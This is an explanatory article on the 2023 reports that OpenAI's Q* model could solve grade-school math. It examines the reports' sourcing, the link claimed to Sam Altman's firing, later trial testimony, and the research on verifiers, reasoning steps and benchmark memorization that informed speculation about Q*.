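# The 2023 report that OpenAI's Q* could solve grade-school math problems

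## What Reuters and The Information reported in November 2023

Q* (pronounced "Q-star") is an internal project at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The public first heard of it on 22 November 2023, when the news agency Reuters and the technology news site The Information each published an article about a model that could solve simple math problems. Some OpenAI staff reportedly thought it could be a breakthrough on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable work. Reuters also tied the model to the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, five days earlier. Readers have often merged three claims that rest on different evidence: that Q* could do the math, that this mattered, and that it contributed to Altman's firing.

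*Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (Associated Press, 2023) recounted that Altman had helped start OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2023 it ran a large commercial business, but a nonprofit board still controlled it. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Its stated reason, which Quartz later quoted, was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave the public almost no detail. More than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Late the following Tuesday the company agreed to take Altman back, and a week later he and Bret Taylor announced his formal return under a new board of Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. The Q* articles came out the day after the agreement, when few people outside the company knew why the board had dismissed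 him.

### The two articles and their sources

*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) relied mainly on two unnamed people "familiar with the matter". Both said that several staff researchers had written to the board before it fired Altman, warning of a powerful AI discovery that could threaten humanity. They described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances against him. The reporters never saw the letter, and the staff who supposedly wrote it did not respond to them. The two sources did not specify what dangers the letter described.

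Only one source described the model's math ability. This person said the new model could solve certain mathematical problems "given vast computing resources". According to this person, it performed only "on the level of grade-school students", but acing such tests had made researchers very optimistic about its future. Tong and colleagues added that Reuters could not independently verify any of this. They gave no score, sample problem or description of the model, and they did not say whether the "vast computing resources" were used to train it or to answer each question, which would be quite different achievements. The belief that Q* might be a breakthrough toward AGI also came from one person.

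In the fullest version of its article, Reuters wrote that multiple sources had confirmed that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team, formed by combining two earlier groups, "Code Gen" and "Math Gen". This was the best-sourced item in the article, but it drew little notice. One person said the team was exploring how to make existing models reason better and eventually do scientific work. Reuters did not say that this team had built Q*.

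The Reuters article ended with a remark Altman made on 16 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. He said that four times in OpenAI's history he had been in the room "when we sort of push the veil of ignorance back", most recently in the past couple of weeks. Reuters added that the board fired him a day later. Altman did not name a project, so linking his remark to Q* is a guess based on the timing.

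The Information published its article the same evening. The technology site The Decoder, which summarized both articles in *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, noted that The Information covered the breakthrough but not the letter. By this account, two researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had built Q* on earlier work by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of the board that fired Altman. A demonstration had been circulating inside the company for several weeks, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was reportedly working to bring the system into OpenAI's products.

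The Information also reported that Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text) more time and computing power to produce an answer. Pachocki and Sidor left OpenAI shortly after Altman was fired and returned with him. If the account is right, the two people closest to the model ended up on Altman's side, which doesn't fit well with the idea that concern about Q* turned its makers against him.

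"Grade-school" seems to be Reuters' phrase, from its single source. In a follow-up the next week, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote instead that Q* "could solve math problems it hadn't seen before", which she called difficult for existing models. She described her publication's original article as "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. Reuters' source gave the level of the problems, while Palazzolo's point was that the model had not simply memorized the answers. The Decoder combined the two descriptions as grade-school problems absent from the training data, which is a more specific claim than either Reuters or Palazzolo made.

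### How the Reuters text changed

At least three versions of the Reuters article survive, all from within about a day, because news agencies revise stories as they develop and the outlets that buy them often keep the first copy they receive. In the earliest, which Reuters supplied to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, OpenAI's only response is a refusal to comment. The second, supplied to The Jerusalem Post among others, includes a correction that an OpenAI spokesperson made after publication. The latest and longest ran in Pakistan's Express Tribune.

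| | Earliest version | Second version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | Researchers "sent the board of directors a letter" | Same | Researchers "wrote a letter to the board of directors" |
| Its role, with the algorithm, in the firing | "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | "a key development ahead of the board's ouster" | "key developments before the board's ouster" |
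| What Mira Murati told staff, according to one source | That a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions" | That Q* existed and that someone had sent the board a letter | An internal message from her "acknowledged" Q* and a letter |
| OpenAI's definition of AGI | AI systems "smarter than humans" | Same | Systems that surpass humans in "most economically valuable tasks" |
| What Altman thought was "in sight" | Not mentioned | AGI | "major advances" |

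The line about Murati matters most because she was OpenAI's chief technology officer and the board had briefly made her interim chief executive. If she had told the whole staff that a letter about Q* set off the firing, that would have come close to official confirmation. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton disputed that account the same night. In a statement published in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), Bolton said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about and had not commented on their accuracy. Reuters then dropped the word "precipitated" and printed the company's version alongside its source's.

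The revisions also made the connection between the letter and Q* less explicit. Only the earliest version has a source mentioning a letter about Q*. In the later versions, Murati mentions a project and a letter, and readers have to infer the connection, as most did. Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune the next morning, in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, that the letter had informed directors of a secret project, Q*, that had led to AI solving grade-school math.

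The new definition of AGI made the reported advance sound less significant, though the change looks minor by comparison. The first two versions equated AGI with superintelligence, a machine smarter than people in general. The latest version is closer to OpenAI's own definition, which is based on how much paid work a system can do.

### The dispute over the letter

Bolton denied only that Murati had vouched for the media reports, not that there was a letter, though The Verge presented her statement as a refutation. An unnamed source did contradict the reports, telling The Verge that the directors had never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the firing.

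*About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, noted that this left one anonymous source against two, and added that neither side needed to be right about the breakthrough itself. Researchers could have written an alarmed letter about a model that did not warrant one, and the model could have been important even if nobody wrote to the board. The two accounts may also be compatible. Reuters changed "sent" to "wrote" without explanation, and the new wording would fit a letter that the researchers drafted but the directors never saw. No copy of the letter has become public.

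Other statements from that month count against a role for Q* in the firing. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive for the last days of the crisis, had already said that the board did not remove Altman over a specific safety issue. Helen Toner, a director who voted to fire Altman, wrote on leaving the board that its decision was about its ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns did not lead to the board's actions.

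Two people familiar with Q* confirmed to the same magazine that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to math problems, but they doubted that it was an alarming breakthrough. Their accounts support the modest part of the story better than the Reuters report alone, and they had no wish to exaggerate it.

### What OpenAI and Altman said

OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters on the substance of the November 2023 claims and has never given an account of them. Altman came closest in an interview with The Verge on 29 November, the day he formally returned. Asked about the Q* reports, he said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak", and added that OpenAI expected progress to remain rapid and meant to make the technology safe. In the same interview, Murati said the crisis would not change the company's approach to safety, adding, "This has nothing to do with safety."

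The Decoder took Altman's use of the word "leak" as indirect confirmation that Q* existed, and pointed out that he could easily have dismissed a made-up story. That seems right, since people do not usually call an invention a leak. But Altman said nothing about what the model could do, and the leaked claims about its abilities could still have been exaggerated.

Altman said little more in March 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him what Q* was. "We are not ready to talk about that," he answered. When Fridman pressed him, Altman said that OpenAI had long thought better reasoning was an important direction, but added, "We haven't cracked the code yet," according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He also said that progress felt "pretty continuous" to him from the inside. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that the research was continuing and had not yet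 produced a finished breakthrough. But Altman had commercial reasons to say little, and he had just complained about OpenAI's leaks.

### Later accounts of the firing

The directors' side came out slowly. In May 2024 Toner gave a long interview about the decision. Her best-known complaint was that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Two journalists published fuller reconstructions in 2025. One of them, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, described disputes over safety approvals and Altman's startup fund, and complaints from Murati and Sutskever, according to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

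The other reconstruction, an Atlantic article adapted from the book *Empire of AI*, comes closer to the fears in the Reuters story. According to Slashdot's account of it, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". This is a serious worry about AGI, but it concerns Altman's character and does not depend on whether Q* had ever solved a problem.

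On 1 October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, who accused Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. Sutskever said that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo at their request, and that Murati had supplied most or all of its screenshots. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

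The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and the witnesses told much the same story in May:

- Murati, in recorded testimony, spoke of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).
- Toner said that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", and Fortune (2026) reported that she listed his honesty, his candor and his resistance to oversight. It began, she testified, when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, according to Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.
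- Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", the creation of safe AGI included, in the account of The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).
- Altman testified that the board had told him little beyond the charge that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported.

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not depend on why the board had fired Altman.

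Neither Q* nor a researchers' letter about it appears in any of this reported testimony. Their absence is not complete proof, because the court unsealed only parts of the 2025 depositions, as The Verge noted in its highlights from the *Musk v. Altman* evidence, and Reuters had never claimed that the letter was more than one grievance among several. Still, Sutskever should have known, since The Information had put him at the origin of the research, he sat on the board, and he wrote the case for dismissal. He and Toner testified that this case was about Altman's honesty, and he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year when the board acted. So a memo from a senior researcher did reach directors before the firing, but it was about Altman. Reuters' sources may have heard of that memo and confused it with something else, though nobody has shown that they did.

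## How well language models did grade-school math before the report

OpenAI already sold a product with the ability that Reuters' source described. The company had published research on grade-school math problems since 2021, and by March 2023 its GPT-4 model solved about nine in ten of them. But such problems had been surprisingly hard for language models, and the methods researchers developed to solve them matter for the rest of the Q* story.

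### Why long sums trip up a text predictor

Predicting the next piece of text works well for "5 + 6 =", because the sum and its answer appear thousands of times in the text a language model learned from. It works badly for a long calculation that nobody has written down before. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave an example in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, in which several people pass apples around and the reader has to work out how many Charlie ends up with:

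| What happens | Susan | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gives Susan 5 apples, then 6 more | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Susan eats 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Susan gives Charlie 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Susan gives Bob the rest, and he eats 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob gives Charlie half of his | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| John gives Charlie 7 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Charlie gives Susan two-thirds of his | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Susan gives Charlie 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

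The answer is 8. No row is difficult, but a model that has to answer immediately has nowhere to keep the running totals, and its training data probably doesn't include the whole calculation. If the model writes out the steps first, it can use each line to predict the next, so its output works as scratch paper. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The name comes from a January 2022 Google paper, which showed that models gave better answers when prompted to reason one step at a time.

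A weakness of chain of thought is that a mistake in an early step usually carries through to the answer. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of getting all eight steps right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At 99% per step, the chance is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. A small improvement in per-step accuracy therefore cuts the failure rate from about one in three to about one in thirteen. With twenty steps, the two models would succeed about 36% and 82% of the time.

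### Many attempts and a verifier

OpenAI researchers introduced GSM8K, the standard test of this skill, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). They hired people to write about 8,500 word problems and set aside roughly 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The researchers wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

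Language models in 2021 did poorly on grade-school math problems. Cobbe and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network) and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the GSM8K training problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. The models had a calculator for the arithmetic, so much of the difficulty must have been in deciding what to calculate. Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. The researchers estimated that, if the trend continued, a model fine-tuned on this data would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. That is more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

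Their alternative was to let the model try many times and have a second model pick the best attempt:

1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, only briefly, so that its attempts at a problem stayed varied.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labeled each one right or wrong according to its final answer.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these labeled solutions to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct.
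4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

This helps because checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, and because a generator that is right only some of the time will often produce at least one correct solution among a hundred attempts. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that adding a verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

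This method requires more test-time computation, the computing power a system uses to answer a question rather than to train. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, probably because a large enough set includes some wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The labels were also imperfect, because a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning still counted as correct. Verifiers much smaller than the generator still worked well, so the researchers suspected that verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning.

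Weeks after the Q* report, *TinyGSM* (2023) described a model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 81.5% on GSM8K with a verifier. The model had been trained on problems and solutions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The earlier estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters had assumed no verifier and no training data beyond GSM8K. With a verifier and additional data, a model millions of times smaller was enough.

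### Checking every step

In May 2023 an OpenAI team applied verifiers to MATH, a harder set of problems from high-school competitions. The team included Ilya Sutskever, whose earlier work Q* reportedly built on. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to train the verifiers. Under outcome supervision, a verifier is trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right, as in the 2021 work. Process supervision gives it feedback on each step, so it doesn't have to infer where a solution went wrong. For this feedback, people labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral.

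The verifier estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. This is the same arithmetic as in the apples example, and one doubtful step is enough to give a long solution a low score.

The generator and verifiers were all built on GPT-4. The verifier trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training. It did better than both the verifier trained on outcomes and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions it could choose from. It regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. Some MATH problems had probably been in GPT-4's training data, so Lightman and colleagues also tested all three methods on questions from science and math exams too recent to have been included.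 The step-trained verifier scored 72.9% on these, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained one and 61.3% for the majority vote.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that process supervision and outcome supervision worked about equally well on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues, who found process supervision better, thought the results differed because they had collected far more feedback.

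In their paper, they used the verifier to choose among solutions but not to improve the generator. They could have done that with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training adjusts it toward whatever earns a reward, here a high score from the verifier. They called this "a natural next step" and wrote that they had left it out on purpose. So six months before the Q* report, OpenAI researchers had a verifier that worked on competition problems and had publicly named using it to train the generator as a next step.

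### GPT-4's score

By then GPT-4 had left little room for improvement on grade-school math tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, lists its score on GSM8K as 92.0%, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 saw five worked examples before each question and wrote out a chain of thought. The best earlier result, 87.3%, came from a system built for the purpose. It combined a verifier with reinforcement learning, so that combination was not new for grade-school problems either.

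GPT-4 had trained on similar problems before it scored 92%, because OpenAI had mixed part of the GSM8K and MATH training sets into its training data to improve its math. OpenAI advised readers to treat the score as "in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning". It also searched the training data for a sample of the test problems themselves and found only about 1% of them, but the search looked for matching text, so it could have missed reworded copies.

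Taken literally, the Reuters report described an ability that was at least eight months old. A model that performed "on the level of grade-school students" in November 2023 would have been no better at math than the one OpenAI's customers were already using. If Q* was an advance, the advance must have been in something Reuters did not describe, such as how the model had learned or what else it could do. GPT-4 still had room to improve at harder math. On the AMC 10, a contest for students in tenth grade and below, it scored 30 points out of 150, between the 6th and 12th percentiles.

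The Information's version, in which Q* solved problems it had not seen before, is harder to dismiss. GSM8K had been on the internet since 2021, so a model could score well on it by memorizing the answers.

### Had the models memorized the answers?

The most direct way to find out is to write new problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this at the data company Scale AI, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models, matched to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved about four problems of either kind in 15 minutes, so the new ones were no harder.

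| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Yi-6B-Chat (01.AI) | 43.7% | 35.7% |

Some smaller models lost up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, and those that lost more also tended to predict the text of GSM8K better, a sign that they had partly memorized it. Even so, Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which it could not have seen. The strongest models lost almost nothing, and GPT-4 did slightly better on the new set. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests between April and July 2024, so they may not have used exactly the GPT-4 of the year before. Their results are still good evidence that OpenAI's existing model could solve grade-school problems it had never seen, so The Information's description, taken literally, fits GPT-4 too.

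A second kind of test alters existing problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these, though GPT-4o barely changed, at 94.9%. Scores fell more when a problem included a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five and answered 185.

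With such clauses added, GPT-4o fell to 63.1%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65 points. OpenAI's o1-preview fell less, to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data and could not reason formally. The results don't fully support this, because schoolbook problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, and a child might well subtract the kiwis too. But the drop is too big to be chance, and the models of 2023, including GPT-4, were likely also easier to mislead than their scores suggested.

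The evidence for the smaller drops, from changed names and numbers, has turned out to be weaker. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their results would not be significant under the statistical test that critics had argued was the right one. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyzed 20 models and found a significant effect in only 8. It also found that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

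Newer models are also harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) took the same 100 problems, varied their wording and format, and added distracting material. Only the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed with the distractions, and the stronger models mostly handled the changes in wording and format. Some small models still show memorization. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the SDAR-Chat models scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K but 2 to 7% lower on GSM1k.

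Researchers have since moved this kind of test to harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 kinds of changes to questions from the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students. Two of the models that anyone can download lost about half their accuracy on average. Most of the closed commercial models held up well, although Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. All the models did fairly well with substituted words, and the downloadable ones did worst when the text was scrambled or encoded, which tests reading more than math.

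## How commentators read the claim, from late 2023 to early 2024

Outsiders had only a few sentences about Q*, and taken literally, these described something GPT-4 could already do. Some commentators laughed at the claim, while others assumed that OpenAI's researchers would not get excited about an old result and tried to infer what the reports had omitted. A few believed the talk of a threat to humanity and added to it.

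### The mockery

The best-known jokes came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had testified alongside Altman at a US Senate hearing that May. Replying to a screenshot of an answer from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, that Australia does not exist, Marcus wrote that he was glad of the breakthrough, because "man things over at Bing are really humming along now", as The Information reported. In his newsletter, he mocked the leap from grade-school tests to great hopes for the future, which he paraphrased as "next year, it will take over the world!"

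Behind the jokes, Marcus was arguing that such breakthroughs seldom deliver what they seem to promise. In 2019 OpenAI demonstrated a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. Marcus argued at the time that the method might not work on other objects, because the cube contained sensors and the lab conditions were carefully controlled. OpenAI closed its robotics division a year or two later. Marcus thought driverless cars had followed the same pattern, with repeated breakthroughs but still no car that could drive safely in an unfamiliar city.

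This is a good reason to doubt that a model that could do school math was close to AGI. It is not evidence about what Q* could do, and Marcus didn't claim it was. He said that he didn't really think Bing was already using Q*, that OpenAI might have something that would change the world, and that the matter was "still an empirical question".

Another joke was that a calculator can already do sums. On 23 November, a reader discussing the Reuters article on the technology site Slashdot asked whether Q* "teaches the AI to use a calculator app". Hetzner raised the same objection in Fortune that morning. He answered that a calculator follows fixed instructions, while a neural network learns patterns from data, so a network that reached correct answers on its own might be capable of "higher reasoning". A simpler answer is that OpenAI's 2021 models had a calculator and still failed most grade-school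 word problems.

A different Slashdot reader objected more convincingly that ChatGPT was already far beyond the level Reuters described. TechCrunch's *Contrary to reports, OpenAI probably isn't building humanity-threatening AI*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, suggested that Q* might be neither monumental nor new. The newsletter Synthedia argued that the story had spread so widely because it suited the interests of so many groups.

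### What the cautious experts said

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review spoke to researchers in AI and mathematics for a newsletter that the blog Stephen's Lighthouse (2023) reposted. Wenda Li, of the University of Edinburgh, said that math is a benchmark for reasoning. A machine that could reason about mathematics might in theory learn other tasks that build on existing information, such as writing code or drawing conclusions from a news article. But Li doubted that language models could learn to reason this way by recognizing patterns, and thought the field might not have the right architectures for reliable math. That judgment was common in 2023, but progress in language models has since made it outdated.

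Katie Collins, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that many math problems require planning over several steps. She also warned against measuring machines by school grades. In a fuller text of the article, republished by Fanatical Futurist (2023), she said that some models fail very simple problems but do well on very hard ones. If she was right, readers could infer little from "grade-school level" about what else Q* could solve. The same article called a system that could solve math equations "a cool development" and listed uses such as personalized tutoring and help for working mathematicians.

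Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was impatient with the speculation. A.Team's *Is OpenAI's Q\* the Next Step Towards AGI?* quoted his phrase "complete nonsense about Q*". He guessed that Q* was probably "OpenAI attempts at planning", because OpenAI had recently hired Noam Brown from Meta and, he believed, had hired him to work on planning. LeCun worked for a competitor, but he knew Brown's research well.

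Karen Hao objected in The Atlantic that AI companies often keep supposed breakthroughs secret, which prevents scientists from agreeing on what the companies have achieved. The secrecy hindered skeptics as much as believers, because nobody outside OpenAI could test Q* on newly written problems. Researchers later used such problems to check whether other models had memorized their answers.

### Four ways a modest score could matter

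Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information agreed with Marcus that people shouldn't get too worked up, but she called the ability to solve unseen problems "a big deal". A low score can matter a lot if the model reached it in a new way. Q*'s method could have been new in at least four ways, and the wording of the reports supports some of them better than others.

The Information wrote only that Q* had not seen the problems. A word problem with new names and numbers is unseen, but its solution may follow a familiar pattern, and GPT-4 could solve many of those. The problems may also have been unlike anything in Q*'s training data, which would be a stronger claim. In that case, Q* must have found a new method rather than adapting a familiar one, as most models do.

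Another possibility is that the answers were almost always right. Small error rates add up over a long argument, as they do over the steps of one problem. At its 92% score, GPT-4 would get 20 grade-school problems in a row right only about 19% of the time, if its errors were independent. Reuters gave no score for Q*. Its source spoke of "acing such tests", which suggests a very high score, though people use "acing" loosely. The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* retold this as "a high level of accuracy".

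Another conjecture is that Q* was a small model that improved steadily as it got more computing power. Researchers often try an idea on a small model first, because a clear trend helps them predict how a large one will perform. A small model that went from 20% to 40% to 60% on school problems each time its computing budget doubled would be more exciting than a large one that stayed at 92%. This would explain why researchers were so optimistic about a child's level of math. However, neither report gave the model's size or described any trend. The only phrase that suggests this reading is "given vast computing resources", which is hard to reconcile with a small model unless the computing was used for answering problems.

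Finally, the model may have learned from data it generated itself. A model that can write solutions, check them and train on the good ones no longer depends on how much text people have written. According to *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* (2023), a video that examined both articles, The Information reported that Sutskever's breakthrough had helped OpenAI get around the shortage of high-quality training data. The video's narrator thought this meant making better use of existing data, though generating new data would also fit. The reports therefore support a connection with the data shortage, but neither described Q* learning from its own solutions.

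A steady trend or a model that taught itself would best explain the excitement inside OpenAI, but the reports contain the least information about these two possibilities.

### Guesses from the name

Most of the technical speculation began with the name, because both halves of it mean something to computer scientists. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) stands for the total reward a system can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. A method called Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error. After each action, the system corrects its old estimate using the reward it received and the best it now expects from the new situation:

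Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and a′ stands for each action available there. The number α sets how large each correction is, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Researchers write Q* for the correct values, which hold if the system always acts as well as possible from then on.

In a math problem, *s* could be the question plus the steps written so far, and *a* the next step. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and later rewards count in full. Then Q*(s, a) is the probability that the final answer is correct after this step, provided every later step is the best one available. A model that had these values could always pick the best next step.

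The star also suggests A* (pronounced "A-star"), a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. It gives every partial route *n* a score, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the distance covered so far and h is the estimated distance left. It always extends the route with the lowest score, so it can abandon a route that started well and go back to another. Marcus thought the name came from A*, which he described as clever but not particularly ominous, since it is often used to move characters around in video games.

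Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, thought the name clearly combined Q-values with A*. He rejected the textbook meaning, the Q-values under the best possible play, as too silly for a real project. But a senior researcher at another AI lab told the narrator of *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* that the textbook meaning was quite possible. The name makes reinforcement learning a reasonable guess, but it is weak evidence for anything more specific, and OpenAI had taken other code names from the science-fiction series *Dune*.

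### Guesses from published research

Other clues came from OpenAI's earlier papers. The verifiers described in them could judge solutions, but the language model still wrote each solution from beginning to end, without going back. Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI showed why this can fail by asking GPT-4 to seat 15 wedding guests at five tables of three, given a list of who refused to sit with whom. With only two tables left, it still had to seat Henry, Louise and Margaret, who all refused to sit with one another.

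GPT-4's third table put Grant next to Ingrid, which the list ruled out, although Lee wrote that none of the model's individual choices was a mistake. His point still holds, because swapping Ingrid for Kimmie fixes that table and leaves the same three people for two tables. The only way to finish the seating is to undo an earlier choice. In May 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind had proposed Tree of Thoughts, a method that lets language models do this by exploring several branching lines of reasoning.

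Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, suggested two days after the reports that OpenAI had put this together with its own work on checking steps:

1. A language model writes several possible next steps for a problem, then several continuations of each, so that its attempts form a tree.
2. A verifier trained on individual steps scores every step in the tree.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward the steps that scored well.

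Lambert thought the "vast computing resources" went into the scoring. People had labeled the steps for OpenAI's May 2023 paper, and an AI system could label far more. He had first suggested a vaguer mixture of Q-learning and A*, which he called a "tin hat theory". He was more confident in the new version because the published tests of both methods used math and other reasoning problems, like the leaked tests of Q*. He had also heard rumors about how OpenAI and its rivals trained their models, but had no source who described Q* itself. He considered the new version a much smaller leap than people believed.

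*Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* reached a similar theory by tracing the people involved. Reuters had mentioned a team called Math Gen, and Altman had publicly credited that team with the step-checking result. The Information had named Łukasz Kaiser as a key member of the GPT-Zero project, which experimented with test-time computation, and Kaiser was a co-author of OpenAI's 2021 paper on verifiers. In September 2023, Brown had advertised jobs in multi-step reasoning at OpenAI, citing the company's 78% score on the MATH test and calling the new plans "even more ambitious". These connections are better evidence than the name because they link people in the news reports to public work. But they show where the research stood in mid-2023, and whatever excited OpenAI's staff may have come later. The narrator admitted that the theory didn't explain the name and might be entirely wrong.

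Lee compared the same ingredients to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chose its moves by playing out thousands of possible games from the current position. One neural network proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so it didn't have to examine every possibility. The parallel with math is close:

| | AlphaGo | A language model doing math |
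|---|---|---|
| Situation | The position on the board | The problem and the steps so far |
| Choice | The next move | The next step |
| Proposes choices | Policy network | Generator |
| Judges them | Value network | Verifier |
| Final result | Win or loss | Right or wrong answer |

Lee guessed that Q* was an attempt to combine language models with this kind of search, and ideally to train the combination by reinforcement learning. He saw two obstacles. The first was that a language model would need an automatic way to check its reasoning. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won, but in May 2023 OpenAI was still paying people to check individual reasoning steps. The second obstacle, which seemed deeper to him, was that people learn about a problem while they work on it, whereas AlphaGo's networks did not change during a game. Lee doubted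 that Q* was the crucial breakthrough to AGI and did not consider it a threat, but he thought it might be an important step toward general reasoning.

### Brown and the price of an answer

Brown had built programs that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy at a high level. When he announced his move to OpenAI in the summer of 2023, he wrote that he wanted to make the methods behind such programs "truly general". The methods used extra computing power on each decision. According to *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?*, he cited a 2021 study by Andy Jones, who found that programs playing the board game Hex could make up for less training by computing more during play.

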